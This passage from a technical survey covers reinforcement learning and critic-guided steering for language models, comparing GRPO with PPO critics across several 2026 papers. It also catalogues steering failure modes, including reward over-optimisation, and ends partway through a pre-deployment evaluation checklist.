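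Researchers have also applied reward guidance to diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a text in parallel or in any order instead of writing from left to right. *FastGuide* (2026) reports that guiding such a model one position at a time raised the reward by 0.6 to 1.0 points over best-of-N, but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long. Best-of-N could have sampled several times as many texts in that time, so the two methods were not compared at equal running time. FastGuide's faster version cuts the time by a factor of 2.8 to 4.4, and its reward stays within 0.75 points of the slower version's. A loss of 0.75 points would erase most or all of the advantage over best-of-N.

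## Critics used while the language model is trained

It is harder for a critic to make learning steadier when the language model is being trained too, because the model keeps changing. Developers discard the critic when training ends. Many stopped training language models with critics in 2025, and in 2026 several research groups asked whether that had been a mistake.

### GRPO and the move away from critics

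GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces the critic's prediction with a comparison. The language model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each response is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantage is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight answers had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

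GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the reasoning that *TPPO* examined, one false claim cut the chance of success by 0.992, but GRPO would penalise it no more than the harmless words around it.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards vary little. When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation in a group of 16 answers is 0.24 if one is right and 0.5 if eight are, so the effect is at most about twofold. Graded rewards have no such limit. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out.

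Developers moved to GRPO after DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with it, showed strong reasoning in early 2025. Wei and colleagues list the reasons developers gave for abandoning critics: lower memory use, simpler code, and doubts about whether critics' estimates were reliable. In the earlier memory calculation, removing a 7-billion-parameter critic cuts PPO's memory use from 240 GB to 128 GB.

GRPO gives every token in a text the same credit, so it is a little surprising that it works on long texts. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the backward pass through a transformer already carries some information about how earlier positions affect later reward. The paper's exact result applies to a continuous approximation of text generation. For real tokens, it proves only a bound on the error, which is tighter when the model is more certain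 of each next token.

### Repairs to the critic in 2025

Some groups kept the critic and tried to fix it. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) traces the main fixes to two methods from 2025. One of them, VC-PPO, trains the critic for a while before it starts updating the policy. It also uses different values of λ for the policy's advantages and the critic's targets, so that the critic can learn from final rewards while the advantages still use some bootstrapping.

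VAPO adds a λ that depends on the length L of the response:

$$\lambda(L) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

This keeps the final reward from almost vanishing at the first tokens of a long text, as it does with a fixed λ. With α = 0.5, λ is 0.99 for a 200-token reply and 0.9998 for a 10,000-token one. In both cases, the final reward has a weight of about 0.14 in the first token's advantage. In general, the weight is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, so a larger α means less bootstrapping. The earlier example of λ = 0.95 on a 200-token reply corresponds to α = 0.1.

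VAPO and its successors reported better results than GRPO, but Wei and colleagues point out that such comparisons usually cover a single batch size and few kinds of task. VAPO used batches of 512 responses.

### PPO against GRPO at different batch sizes

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, to find out when each method is better. They used the same actor objective for both and varied the batch size, the task and α. In most of the runs, they trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions.

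For mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-3B Base on 10,000 problems, with three random seeds per setting. For longer tasks, they trained Qwen3.5-4B to work in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, with one seed. The table gives average test scores, in per cent, across five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks. Before training, the models scored 20.0 on the mathematics benchmarks and 18.0 on the terminal benchmarks.

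| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
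| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO scores higher than GRPO at small batches in both tasks. In mathematics, GRPO overtakes the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO at 1,024 responses and matches the lightly bootstrapped versions at the largest batches. Heavy bootstrapping offers little benefit here even when data are scarce, since α = 0.5 scores higher than α = 0.1 at every batch size except 64, where they are 0.2 points apart.

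GRPO is at a particular disadvantage with the smallest batch, which has four responses per update. It compares two answers to each of two problems, and any pair with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update. PPO can use the four responses on four different problems.

The comparison also favours PPO because its critic trained on 3,200 mathematics responses from the original model before the main runs began, and the batch sizes don't reflect this extra data. At a batch size of 4, the main run used only 3,200 responses, so PPO had twice as much data as GRPO. At a batch size of 16, PPO had 25% more, and at larger sizes the difference hardly matters.

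In the control tasks, GRPO generally needed larger batches to overtake PPO when episodes were longer. On Pendulum, it led heavily bootstrapped PPO from a batch size of 4 with 5 actions per episode, 256 with 25 actions, and 65,536 with 200 actions. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions, both lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO still led GRPO at the largest batch size. Terminal work also reached parity later than mathematics, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, so episode length may not be the reason.

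Using a critic can greatly reduce computation. In the terminal task, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 GPU-hours exclude about 50 for pretraining the critic, which several runs shared. A single run would need about 141 in total, still less than half of GRPO's total. At 2,048 responses, however, GRPO matches PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

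The terminal results come from only one seed. Their error bars cover repeated tests of the same trained model and leave out variation between training runs, so the results are less certain than the error bars suggest.

### The direction of the gradient

Wei and colleagues turn the trade-off between bias and noise into a formula for how well the estimated gradient points in the right direction. They measure direction by the cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one, which is 1 when the two agree and 0 when they are at right angles. The expected cosine is approximately

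$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $B$ is the number of responses in the batch. The alignment $c$ is the cosine that the estimate would reach with unlimited data, and the noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single response's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, give PPO an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 200, and GRPO an alignment of 1.0 and a noise scale of 1,000:

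| Batch size | PPO's expected cosine | GRPO's expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 256 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1,222 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The critic makes each response more informative, but PPO can never exceed 0.8. Setting the two formulas equal gives the crossover:

$$B^* = \frac{0.8^2 \times 1{,}000 - 1.0^2 \times 200}{1.0^2 - 0.8^2} \approx 1{,}220.$$

Less bootstrapping would raise both PPO's alignment and its noise. With an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 400, the crossover moves to about 5,150, and beyond that point GRPO's lead cannot exceed 0.05. A lead that small would look like a tie in most experiments, as it did in the language-model results.

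The formula also gives a reason to expect critics to help more on long tasks. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues prove that the gradient's variance has an upper limit proportional to the number of actions. If both noise scales grew tenfold, the crossover would too. On HalfCheetah, lengthening episodes from 5 to 200 actions raised GRPO's noise scale from 144 to 4,032.

They tested the formula by estimating the true gradient at many points in training, using about two million episodes for each. The formula's median error in the cosine was 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. On HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, and it had less noise in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the formula predicts that the critic would not help at any batch size.

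These tests used policies with a few thousand weights and updates that depended only on the gradient's direction. The language models instead used AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, and learned partly from responses written by slightly older versions of the policy. The formula is therefore an explanation that fits the language-model results, but nobody has yet confirmed it by making the same measurements on those models.

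### EasyPPO: how a critic can upset training

In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Q♯, consider the critic a major source of instability in PPO and identify two problems in how it learns.

Some responses reach the length limit before they finish. Their rewards are a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning, so developers often leave these responses out of the actor's updates. If developers also leave them out of the critic's updates, the critic learns the average reward among finished responses, and training then maximises that average without penalising failure to finish.

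Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its responses, and the finished ones average a reward of 0.5. Another finishes only 20%, but those average 0.7. If unfinished responses get zero reward, the overall averages are 0.45 and 0.14, yet this kind of training pushes the model toward the second policy. In an experiment on programming problems, the reward among finished responses rose while the share of unfinished responses approached 100%.

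EasyPPO leaves unfinished responses out of the actor's updates but still trains the critic on them. For the first policy, the critic then predicts 0.45, so finished responses have an average advantage of 0.05 and training makes finishing more likely. For the second, their average advantage is 0.56, so the correction grows as the problem gets worse.

The other problem is that some prompts have much noisier rewards than others. Even when the critic correctly predicts a prompt's average reward, each individual reward still pulls the prediction up or down. The average squared size of that pull is proportional to the variance of the reward, so it is 36 times larger for a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.30 than for one with 0.05. A few noisy prompts can then dominate an update.

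Zhou and colleagues divide each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. They set a minimum for the divisor so that prompts with near-constant rewards don't get enormous weights. A critic with enough capacity and data would still learn the same values, because the weights change only how much each prompt counts. They also split each batch into four smaller ones for the critic. Training scales down any gradient above a fixed size, so an extreme response can shrink the contribution of every other response in its batch, and a smaller batch has fewer of them.

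Without the weighting, splitting the batch harmed training, and in one test it turned a temporary fall in reward into a lasting collapse. With the weighting, training was stable whether or not the batch was split.

They trained 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models on programming with graded scores, competition mathematics, and questions that require repeated web-style searches. Each update used 512 or 1,024 responses. These are the best validation scores out of 100:

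| Method | Programming | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, unfinished responses left out of actor updates | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

HL-Gauss PPO trains a critic to predict a distribution over ranges of reward, much as Q♯ does. EasyPPO was the only method tested that did not collapse on any task. The VAPO runs omitted one of VAPO's extra losses, so their scores may understate the full method's performance.

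The scores come from one run per method and task. EasyPPO's lead of 1.46 points in mathematics is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test. The evidence on stability is somewhat better because Zhou and colleagues repeated the programming experiment with three critic initialisations. Two of the three PPO runs that left unfinished responses out of the actor's updates collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did.

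The ordinary PPO runs used λ = 1, so the critic served only as a baseline and bootstrapping cannot have caused the runs to collapse. Zhou and colleagues did not compare against GRPO, which has no critic, so they show that a better-trained critic can stabilize PPO but not that using one works better than using none.

### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Qi and colleagues compared a repaired critic with a method that has no critic. They developed their recipe, BPCO, on a deliberately easy test, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve some of the time. A sound method should reach nearly 100% on these problems, so a lower score points to a fault in the method.

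PPO's training reward rose and then collapsed. PPO limits the ratio by which a token's probability can change, so a 20% limit lets a probability of 0.80 rise to 0.96 but a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012. The first fix, made to the actor, replaced this with a limit on the absolute change. Training was then stable at λ = 1 but became unstable again at λ = 0.99, where the critic's predictions enter the advantages.

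Qi and colleagues then changed the critic's output. Most critics can predict any number, even when the reward must lie between 0 and 1, and theirs did predict values outside that range. They passed the raw output $z$ through a function that cannot leave it:

$$\hat V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}\right).$$

This made training more stable at λ = 0.99. They then followed VC-PPO and trained the critic on final rewards while keeping λ = 0.99 for the actor, which made learning faster and even more stable.

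They also stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. As a policy approaches its best performance, its advantages and updates should shrink. If the advantages' standard deviation has fallen to 0.02, rescaling multiplies them by 50 and turns leftover noise into a large update. Finally, they adopted VAPO's length-dependent λ, with α = 0.4.

In the larger tests, the baseline critic also used VC-PPO's separate targets and VAPO's λ, so BPCO differed from it only in its bounded predictions and unscaled advantages. The baseline without a critic was Dr. GRPO, which sampled 16 responses per problem, while BPCO sampled one. Every method used the same total number of responses.

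With about 40,300 problems, BPCO beat both the other critic and Dr. GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also beat both on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. On the base version of that model, it beat the other critic and did about as well as Dr. GRPO. On open-ended questions graded by another language model, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

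Qi and colleagues present these results as training curves, so the gains are hard to quantify. They acknowledge that matching the number of responses does not account for the computation and memory that the critic needs.

The findings suggest a weakness in Wei and colleagues' comparison, where PPO used an ordinary output layer for the critic and rescaled its advantages in each batch. A BPCO-style critic might have kept its lead over GRPO at larger batches. However, the two papers do not strictly conflict, because BPCO's small test used 256 responses per update, and at that size Wei and colleagues also found PPO with α = 0.5 ahead in mathematics.

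### EVPO: deciding when to use the critic

The other papers choose a method before training starts. Pan and colleagues let the choice change during training, according to the critic's explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - \hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

EVPO measures the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for. When this share is above zero, EVPO uses the critic as the baseline. Otherwise, it uses the average reward of the sampled responses, as GRPO does.

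Zero is the right threshold if the critic's errors are independent of the luck in how each text ends. The explained variance is then

$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) - \mathrm{Var}(\text{critic's errors})}{\mathrm{Var}(R)},$$

which is positive exactly when the true values vary more than the critic's errors do. In the two-token example, after the first token, the true values have a variance of 0.024 and the rewards 0.108. Even a perfect critic would therefore have an explained variance of only 0.22. If the critic's errors had a variance of 0.04, the figure would be −0.15 and the plain average would be the better baseline.

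Pan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two grid games and a simulated shopping site, and a 7-billion-parameter one on mathematics. The best validation success rates were:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 0.314 | 0.156 | 0.604 |
| FrozenLake (grid navigation) | 0.611 | 0.234 | 0.684 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.252 | 0.143 | 0.303 |
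| Mathematics | 0.373 | 0.379 | 0.416 |

PPO did much better than GRPO on the tasks with many turns, which fits the idea that critics help more when a single reward follows a long chain of actions. The mathematics result is weak because each score comes from 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, and EVPO's lead over the next-best method, a GRPO variant called DAPO, amounts to one problem.

On Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps, while the actor learned slowly and erratically. Using the average reward instead of the critic for the first 50 steps helped, and so did training the critic for 200 steps before the actor started. Much of EVPO's advantage may therefore come from avoiding an untrained critic, which VC-PPO had already done by pretraining the critic. On FrozenLake, EVPO returned to using the average more often after about step 80, when progress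 stalled, so a useful critic can become less useful later in training.

If the program knows the true explained variance, the switch guarantees a variance no higher than that of either fixed baseline. In practice the program estimates explained variance from a small batch, and Pan and colleagues give no limit on how often the estimate has the wrong sign. Lower variance in the advantages also does not guarantee a better final model.

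A high explained variance can be misleading too. Qi and colleagues found that it rose almost to 1 when they measured it against bootstrapped targets, because the critic was partly predicting its own earlier output. EVPO avoids this problem by comparing the critic's predictions with the rewards the responses actually received. In Zhou and colleagues' programming experiment, explained variance with HL-Gauss came close to 1 only after the actor had collapsed.

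### Lessons for a critic on a frozen model

Freezing the language model rules out several of these failures. The policy cannot drift towards unfinished responses, and the critic cannot go out of date as training continues. Extreme predictions and uneven noise between prompts can still affect a critic for a frozen model, because they come from fitting a network to random rewards. None of the four critic papers compares training a policy with steering a frozen one.

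The critic pretraining that VC-PPO and Wei and colleagues use is the closest link between actor-critic training and steering. Before the policy changes, the critic learns the values of a fixed language model from texts that model generated, exactly as a steering critic does. Actor-critic training then changes the policy, while steering keeps the model fixed and uses the critic to guide its output.

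Bounding the critic's predictions should work without changes when the language model is frozen. Without a bound, if β = 5 and the reward cannot exceed 1, a token with a predicted reward of 1.5 gets about 12 times the weight of an equally probable token correctly predicted to earn 1. Monte Carlo targets also work with a frozen model.

A steering critic's training data should also include unfinished responses if the reward treats them as failures. Suppose half the continuations of an opening hit the length limit and get a reward of 0, while the rest average 0.9. The opening's value is 0.45, but a critic trained only on the finished half would predict 0.9 and steer the model towards texts that often fail to end. Weighting prompts by their noise may also help, though it requires several responses to each prompt.

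Explained variance needs more careful interpretation because much of the variation in rewards can come from some prompts being easier than others. A critic that could only tell easy prompts from hard ones could have a high explained variance and still be unable to rank candidate tokens.

A critic used only in training can also use information that the language model lacks. Wei and colleagues gave their critic the reference answer and a worked solution. By the last token, its predictions explained 97% of the variance in reward, compared with 53% for a critic without this information. But the language models trained with the two critics had average test scores within 0.3 points of each other. A steering critic can rarely use a reference answer, because a user who already had the answer would not need the model to write it.

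The results on batch size do not transfer to steering, because steering makes no gradient updates. During training, errors in a baseline partly average out over thousands of responses, and the actual rewards still determine which way the policy moves. When Pan and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to a trained critic whose values averaged about 0.5 in size, training got worse but did not collapse completely. If a steering critic had independent errors of that size on two candidates whose values differed by 0.02, it would rank them wrongly almost half the time. The program would use that ranking to choose a token, and would receive no reward during generation to correct it.

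## How steering goes wrong and how to check for it

Steering can fail in at least six ways. Several produce the same symptom, text that the critic scores highly and readers dislike, but they need different remedies. For example, more training data helps a critic that is inaccurate on steered text, but it does not fix a reward model that overrates flattery.

| Failure | Visible sign | Test | Remedy |
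|---|---|---|---|
| Steered prefixes missing from the critic's training data | Predictions well above the rewards that follow | Accuracy on steered prefixes | Training on steered prefixes |
| Small errors that compound | A habit that grows with the length of the text | Comparison with the base model's own successful texts | Weaker steering, larger blocks, backtracking |
| Over-optimised reward | Higher reward, lower ratings from independent judges | Judges' ratings at several values of β | Smaller β, a penalty on unusual texts |
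| Lost fluency or variety | Odd wording, or nearly the same reply every time | Perplexity and the share of distinct replies | Smaller β, fewer steered tokens |
| Wanted text almost absent from the base model | Little change in reward at any β | Best of several hundred unsteered texts | A better prompt, or training the weights |
| Critic limited to one model, length or kind of prompt | Gains that vanish after a change | Accuracy in the new setting | New rollouts and a retrained critic |

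### Prefixes missing from the training data

The critic learns from text generated by the base model, but during steering it scores prefixes generated by the steered model. Suppose formal words make up a tenth of the base model's choices and steering raises their share to half. After 20 choices, a steered text typically contains ten formal words. Only about one in 140,000 base-model texts contains ten or more by that point, so a training set of 10,000 rollouts probably includes no prefixes like the ones the critic has to score.

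A critic can have this problem even if its average error on the base model's texts is low. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example, given here with 20 tokens. Each token is 0 or 1, and the base model picks at random. The reward is about 1 for only one text, which consists of ten zeros followed by a particular sequence of ten digits. It is about 0.001 for other texts that begin with ten zeros, and 0 for the rest. The critic is exact for the first ten tokens but then ignores the particular sequence. Its relative error, averaged over the base model's texts, is at most about 0.1%, because few of them begin with ten zeros. Under the ratio rule, steering with an exact critic would produce the best text half the time, but steering with this one produces it about once in 1,000 attempts.

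In practice the damage may be small. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) steered language-model agents in a grid world, using a value predictor trained only on valid actions. Steering raised the rate of invalid actions from 0 to 0.17% in one model and left it at 0 in two others. But a grid world offers few kinds of action, so it is a much milder test than open-ended text.

Q♯ addresses this directly by having the steered model write the beginning of each training text. Under the ratio rule, a good token is almost never chosen if the critic wrongly predicts a value close to zero for it. Rohatgi and colleagues also suggest preventing this by adding a small constant, proportional to the prompt's average reward, to every prediction. Their proof requires the critic's errors to be small compared with that average.

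### Small errors over many tokens

Suppose an error in the critic raises the odds of one kind of token over another by a factor of 1.05, and a text contains 100 choices between the two. A text that takes the favoured option every time becomes 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times as likely relative to one that never takes it. Under the exponential rule with β = 5, an error of 0.01 in the critic's value produces a per-token factor of about 1.05. Doubling β squares the factor for the whole text, to about 17,000.

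These figures compare two extremes that the model rarely writes. If the base model takes each option half the time, the steered model takes the favoured one 51.2% of the time. After 100 such choices, the two models' distributions over texts overlap by about 90%. After 10,000, which a long piece of reasoning might contain, they overlap by about 22%. For a similar example, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the gap between the steered and the intended distribution grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until the two barely overlap.

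In their example, the critic's error on any prefix never exceeds a fixed percentage, which can be small. The errors accumulate because the program rescales the probabilities at every token. An overestimate raises the chance of the token that caused it, and the next rescaling drops the overestimate from the calculation but does not undo that increase.

Errors with random signs mostly cancel. A hundred independent errors of 5% typically combine to a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. This may explain a result in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, which added random noise to the critic's values at every step. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, ordinary controlled decoding kept a harmlessness score between 0.795 and 0.830 at all five noise levels, compared with 0.76 for the unsteered model. The paper's own method did better in 14 of 15 settings across three datasets. But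 a method that passes this test can still fail when the critic consistently favours one kind of token.

A critic can also be useless because it reacts one token late. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the reward is the share of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, and the critic's prediction ignores the latest digit. Every prediction is within a factor of two of the true value, but both candidates for the next digit always get the same score. The steered model therefore writes 50% ones, while exact steering would produce 73%. Something similar could happen in mathematics, where a mistake may become obvious only on the next line.

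### Going back to correct a mistake

A late critic can still identify a bad token if the program is able to delete it. Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, adds one possible move to ordinary steering. From the text so far, $s$, the program chooses between

- adding a token $a$, with weight $\pi_0(a \mid s)\,\hat V(s \oplus a)$;
- deleting the last token, with weight $\hat V(s)$.

Here $\hat V$ predicts the quantity the steering rule uses, such as the reward in the ratio rule or $e^{\beta R}$ in the exact exponential rule. If the critic gave $s$ a value of 0.6 but gives its continuations an average of 0.2, the program deletes the last token with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

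Over a long run, the program moves from $s$ to $s \oplus a$ as often as it moves back, and the frequency of each move is proportional to the base model's probability of writing $s \oplus a$ times $\hat V(s \oplus a)$. From a finished text, the only move is back to the same text without its last token. How often the program visits a finished text therefore depends only on that text's probability and value. If the program uses the true reward as the value of finished texts, they appear in exactly the intended proportions. The critic's errors on unfinished texts affect only how long the program takes to reach these proportions.

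Backtracking can make generation very slow. With an exact critic, moving forward and moving back have equal total weight, so the program goes back half the time. Reaching a length of $H$ tokens then takes roughly $H^2$ moves, so a 200-token reply takes about 40,000 moves instead of the 200 that ordinary steering needs. Working in blocks of 20 tokens cuts this to about 100 moves, though each move then requires sampling whole blocks. The guarantee also assumes that the critic is accurate to within a fixed factor on every prefix. For a critic whose error is small only on average, Rohatgi and colleagues prove the weaker result that most of the intended texts do not become too rare, and their bound on the running time grows with the fifth power of the length.

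The experiments used short texts and small models. On strings of 32 brackets, no setting of the two rival block methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with token-by-token steering, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the test cases and on the share of distinct outputs. The practical version of VGB stops at the first finished text, which the theory does not cover. These results show that backtracking can correct some biases, but not that it is worth the computation for ordinary replies.

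Always taking the highest-valued options can't replace backtracking, even if every value is correct. Greedy decoding keeps only the best continuation at each step, while beam search keeps the best few. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, again with 20 random digits, a text that begins with 1 always gets a reward of about 0.002. A text that begins with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise, so its value after the first digit is about 0.001. Beam search discards every text beginning with 0, even when it keeps up to 512 texts at a time, and ends with a reward of about 0.002. Exact sampling with the ratio rule produces a text beginning with 0 a third of the time, and that text always gets a reward of 1.

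Part of the problem is that these values assume the base model will write the rest, which is also a problem for the mean-value rule. But even in a second example that uses the corrected values, beam search scores only 0.5, while sampling averages about 0.67. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that greedy methods score higher in other cases.

### Rising reward and worse text

Selecting texts with high reward-model scores also selects for texts that the model overrates. If 100 texts are equally good and their scores differ only by random error, the top score will on average be 2.5 standard deviations too high. Reward models also have consistent biases, such as scoring certain formatting too highly, and steering can exploit these at every token.

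Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect with best-of-K, which has no critic to confuse the result. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and sampled up to 512 answers per question. Their remedy trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract its error from the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

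| Test | Reward alone, best K | Reward alone, K = 512 | Reward and penalty, K = 512 | Penalty alone, K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests, although the small network was trained only on GSM8K answers. On the other two tests, the penalty worked better without the reward than with it, so a developer who tries the penalty should also test it alone. The penalty could also be used with a steering critic, but Yu and colleagues did not test that.

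Best-of-512 has a KL divergence of at most 5.2, well below the limit of 10 that Mudgal and colleagues set for their comparisons. A low divergence therefore does not prove that the reward is still a good guide.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the point at which the true reward starts to fall while the measured reward and the divergence keep rising. They overgeneralize in claiming that, for best-of-K and the exact exponential rule, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, which would make the best setting easy to find. As a counterexample, suppose the true reward is 1 for texts whose scores lie between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.001%, and 0 for the rest. It averages 0.30 for a single text, 0.39 for best-of-3, 0.01 for best-of-20 and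 nearly 1 for best-of-1,000,000. This reward is contrived, and a single peak is probably the usual pattern, but a developer should test a range of strengths.

Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, finds the threshold from samples that have both a measured and a true score, so it requires true scores from human ratings or checked answers.

Steering with a critic can exploit either the critic or the reward model. If the critic's predictions rise but the reward model's scores for the finished texts do not, the steering is exploiting the critic, and better training data may help. If both rise but independent judges see no improvement, the problem is the reward model, and a more accurate critic could make the text worse. PPO's concise summaries in Han and colleagues' experiment fit the second pattern. They earned more reward than the steered summaries, but GPT-4 preferred the steered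 ones.

### Lost fluency and variety

A large β turns small differences in value into large differences in probability. Suppose a reply contains ten choices between two equally probable options, and the critic gives one option 0.60 and the other 0.55. Two replies make the same ten choices about 0.1% of the time without steering and 22% of the time at β = 50. If the difference of 0.05 is an error, the replies become less varied without getting better.

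Perplexity detects odd wording but not repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict. A developer should therefore also sample many replies to each prompt and count the distinct ones.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* attributes the damage from strong steering to noise in the critic and conflict with the model's own distribution, and proposes steering only at uncertain tokens. With blockwise selection, a developer can instead draw a block with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat V}$, which sometimes keeps a block that the critic ranks second. Khalaf and colleagues study the same sampling method for complete replies.

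### Text the base model almost never writes

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exact exponential rule can make a text at most $e^{\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the frozen model. At β = 5 that is a factor of 148, which can raise a probability of one in a million to about one in 7,000. Scoring only the top k tokens limits steering further, because the critic cannot single out a token outside the top k.

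Steering can produce a text even when the base model gives the text as a whole a very low probability. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that doubling the probability of each token makes a text of $H$ tokens $2^H$ times as likely, or about a million times for 20 tokens. The ratio rule can raise token probabilities in this way when the reward is 0 or 1 and the critic is accurate. Steering is hard when the text needs at least one token to which the base model gives almost no probability, or when the behaviour is so rare that the rollouts may not contain a single example.

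In *Sparse Junction Steering*, Llama 3 base models caught up with their instruction-trained versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, which the paper attributes to the base models' lack of fluency. *VG-Steer* (2026) found a similar limit in robotics, where a policy that succeeded 0.5% of the time on one set of tasks had little competent behaviour to steer.

Before training a critic, a developer can sample a few hundred texts for each of several prompts and read the ones with the highest rewards. If none is good enough, a better prompt or a worked example may help, as it did with GPT-3.5. If neither helps, the developer has to train the language model's weights.

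### A new model, length or kind of prompt

A critic predicts how one model will finish one kind of text, so its values can be wrong if the model or the kind of text changes. Yet Mudgal and colleagues' critics worked on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining. In *Sparse Junction Steering*, critics with 4 billion parameters successfully steered Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion. Those critics learned from existing datasets rather than from a smaller model's rollouts, so their success is weak evidence of how well a critic trained on one model's texts works with another model.

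Texts longer than those in the critic's training data contain positions it has never seen, and they give its errors more tokens over which to compound. A critic tested on 100-token replies may fail on 1,000-token ones even if its error per token stays the same. After a change like this, a developer should generate new rollouts and measure the critic's accuracy again. Retraining can start from the old critic.

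### An evaluation before deployment

These six checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. Measure the critic's accuracy at several positions in the text, on both base-model and steered prefixes. The frozen model should finish every prefix, because its continuations are what the critic predicts. With 200 prefixes per position, ten completions each and a reward of 0 or 1, sampling noise in the average is at most about 0.011. Stop if the critic overestimates steered prefixes by about as much as steering raises the reward, or if it no longer ranks them correctly.

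This check will miss the error of 0.01 in the compounding example, which would take about 20,000 completions of each kind of token to detect. If the reward is 0 or 1, a better test for compounding is to compare the lengths and common phrases of steered successes with those of unsteered ones, because exact steering leaves the relative frequencies of successful texts unchanged. A difference that grows with the length of the text is a reason to stop.

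2. Plot reward against KL divergence at five or more values of β, with the critic's predictions on the same graph. Stop if the reward is flat or falling at the intended β while the divergence is still rising.

3. Show pairs of steered and unsteered texts to a judge that played no part in training, and have people rate some of the same pairs. The judge should not be a close relative of the reward model. *Sparse Junction Steering* used separate reward models for training and evaluation, but both came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and may share errors, so its additional check with GPT-4o was worthwhile. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Stop if the steered text wins less than 55% of the time, or if a smaller β wins more often.

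4. Compare steering with best-of-K at equal computation. With twenty candidates per token and a critic a tenth of the language model's size, the fair rival is about best-of-3. If the critic and the reward model are both as large as the language model, it is about best-of-10. Stop if best-of-K does as well, unless users need to start reading before a whole reply is ready.

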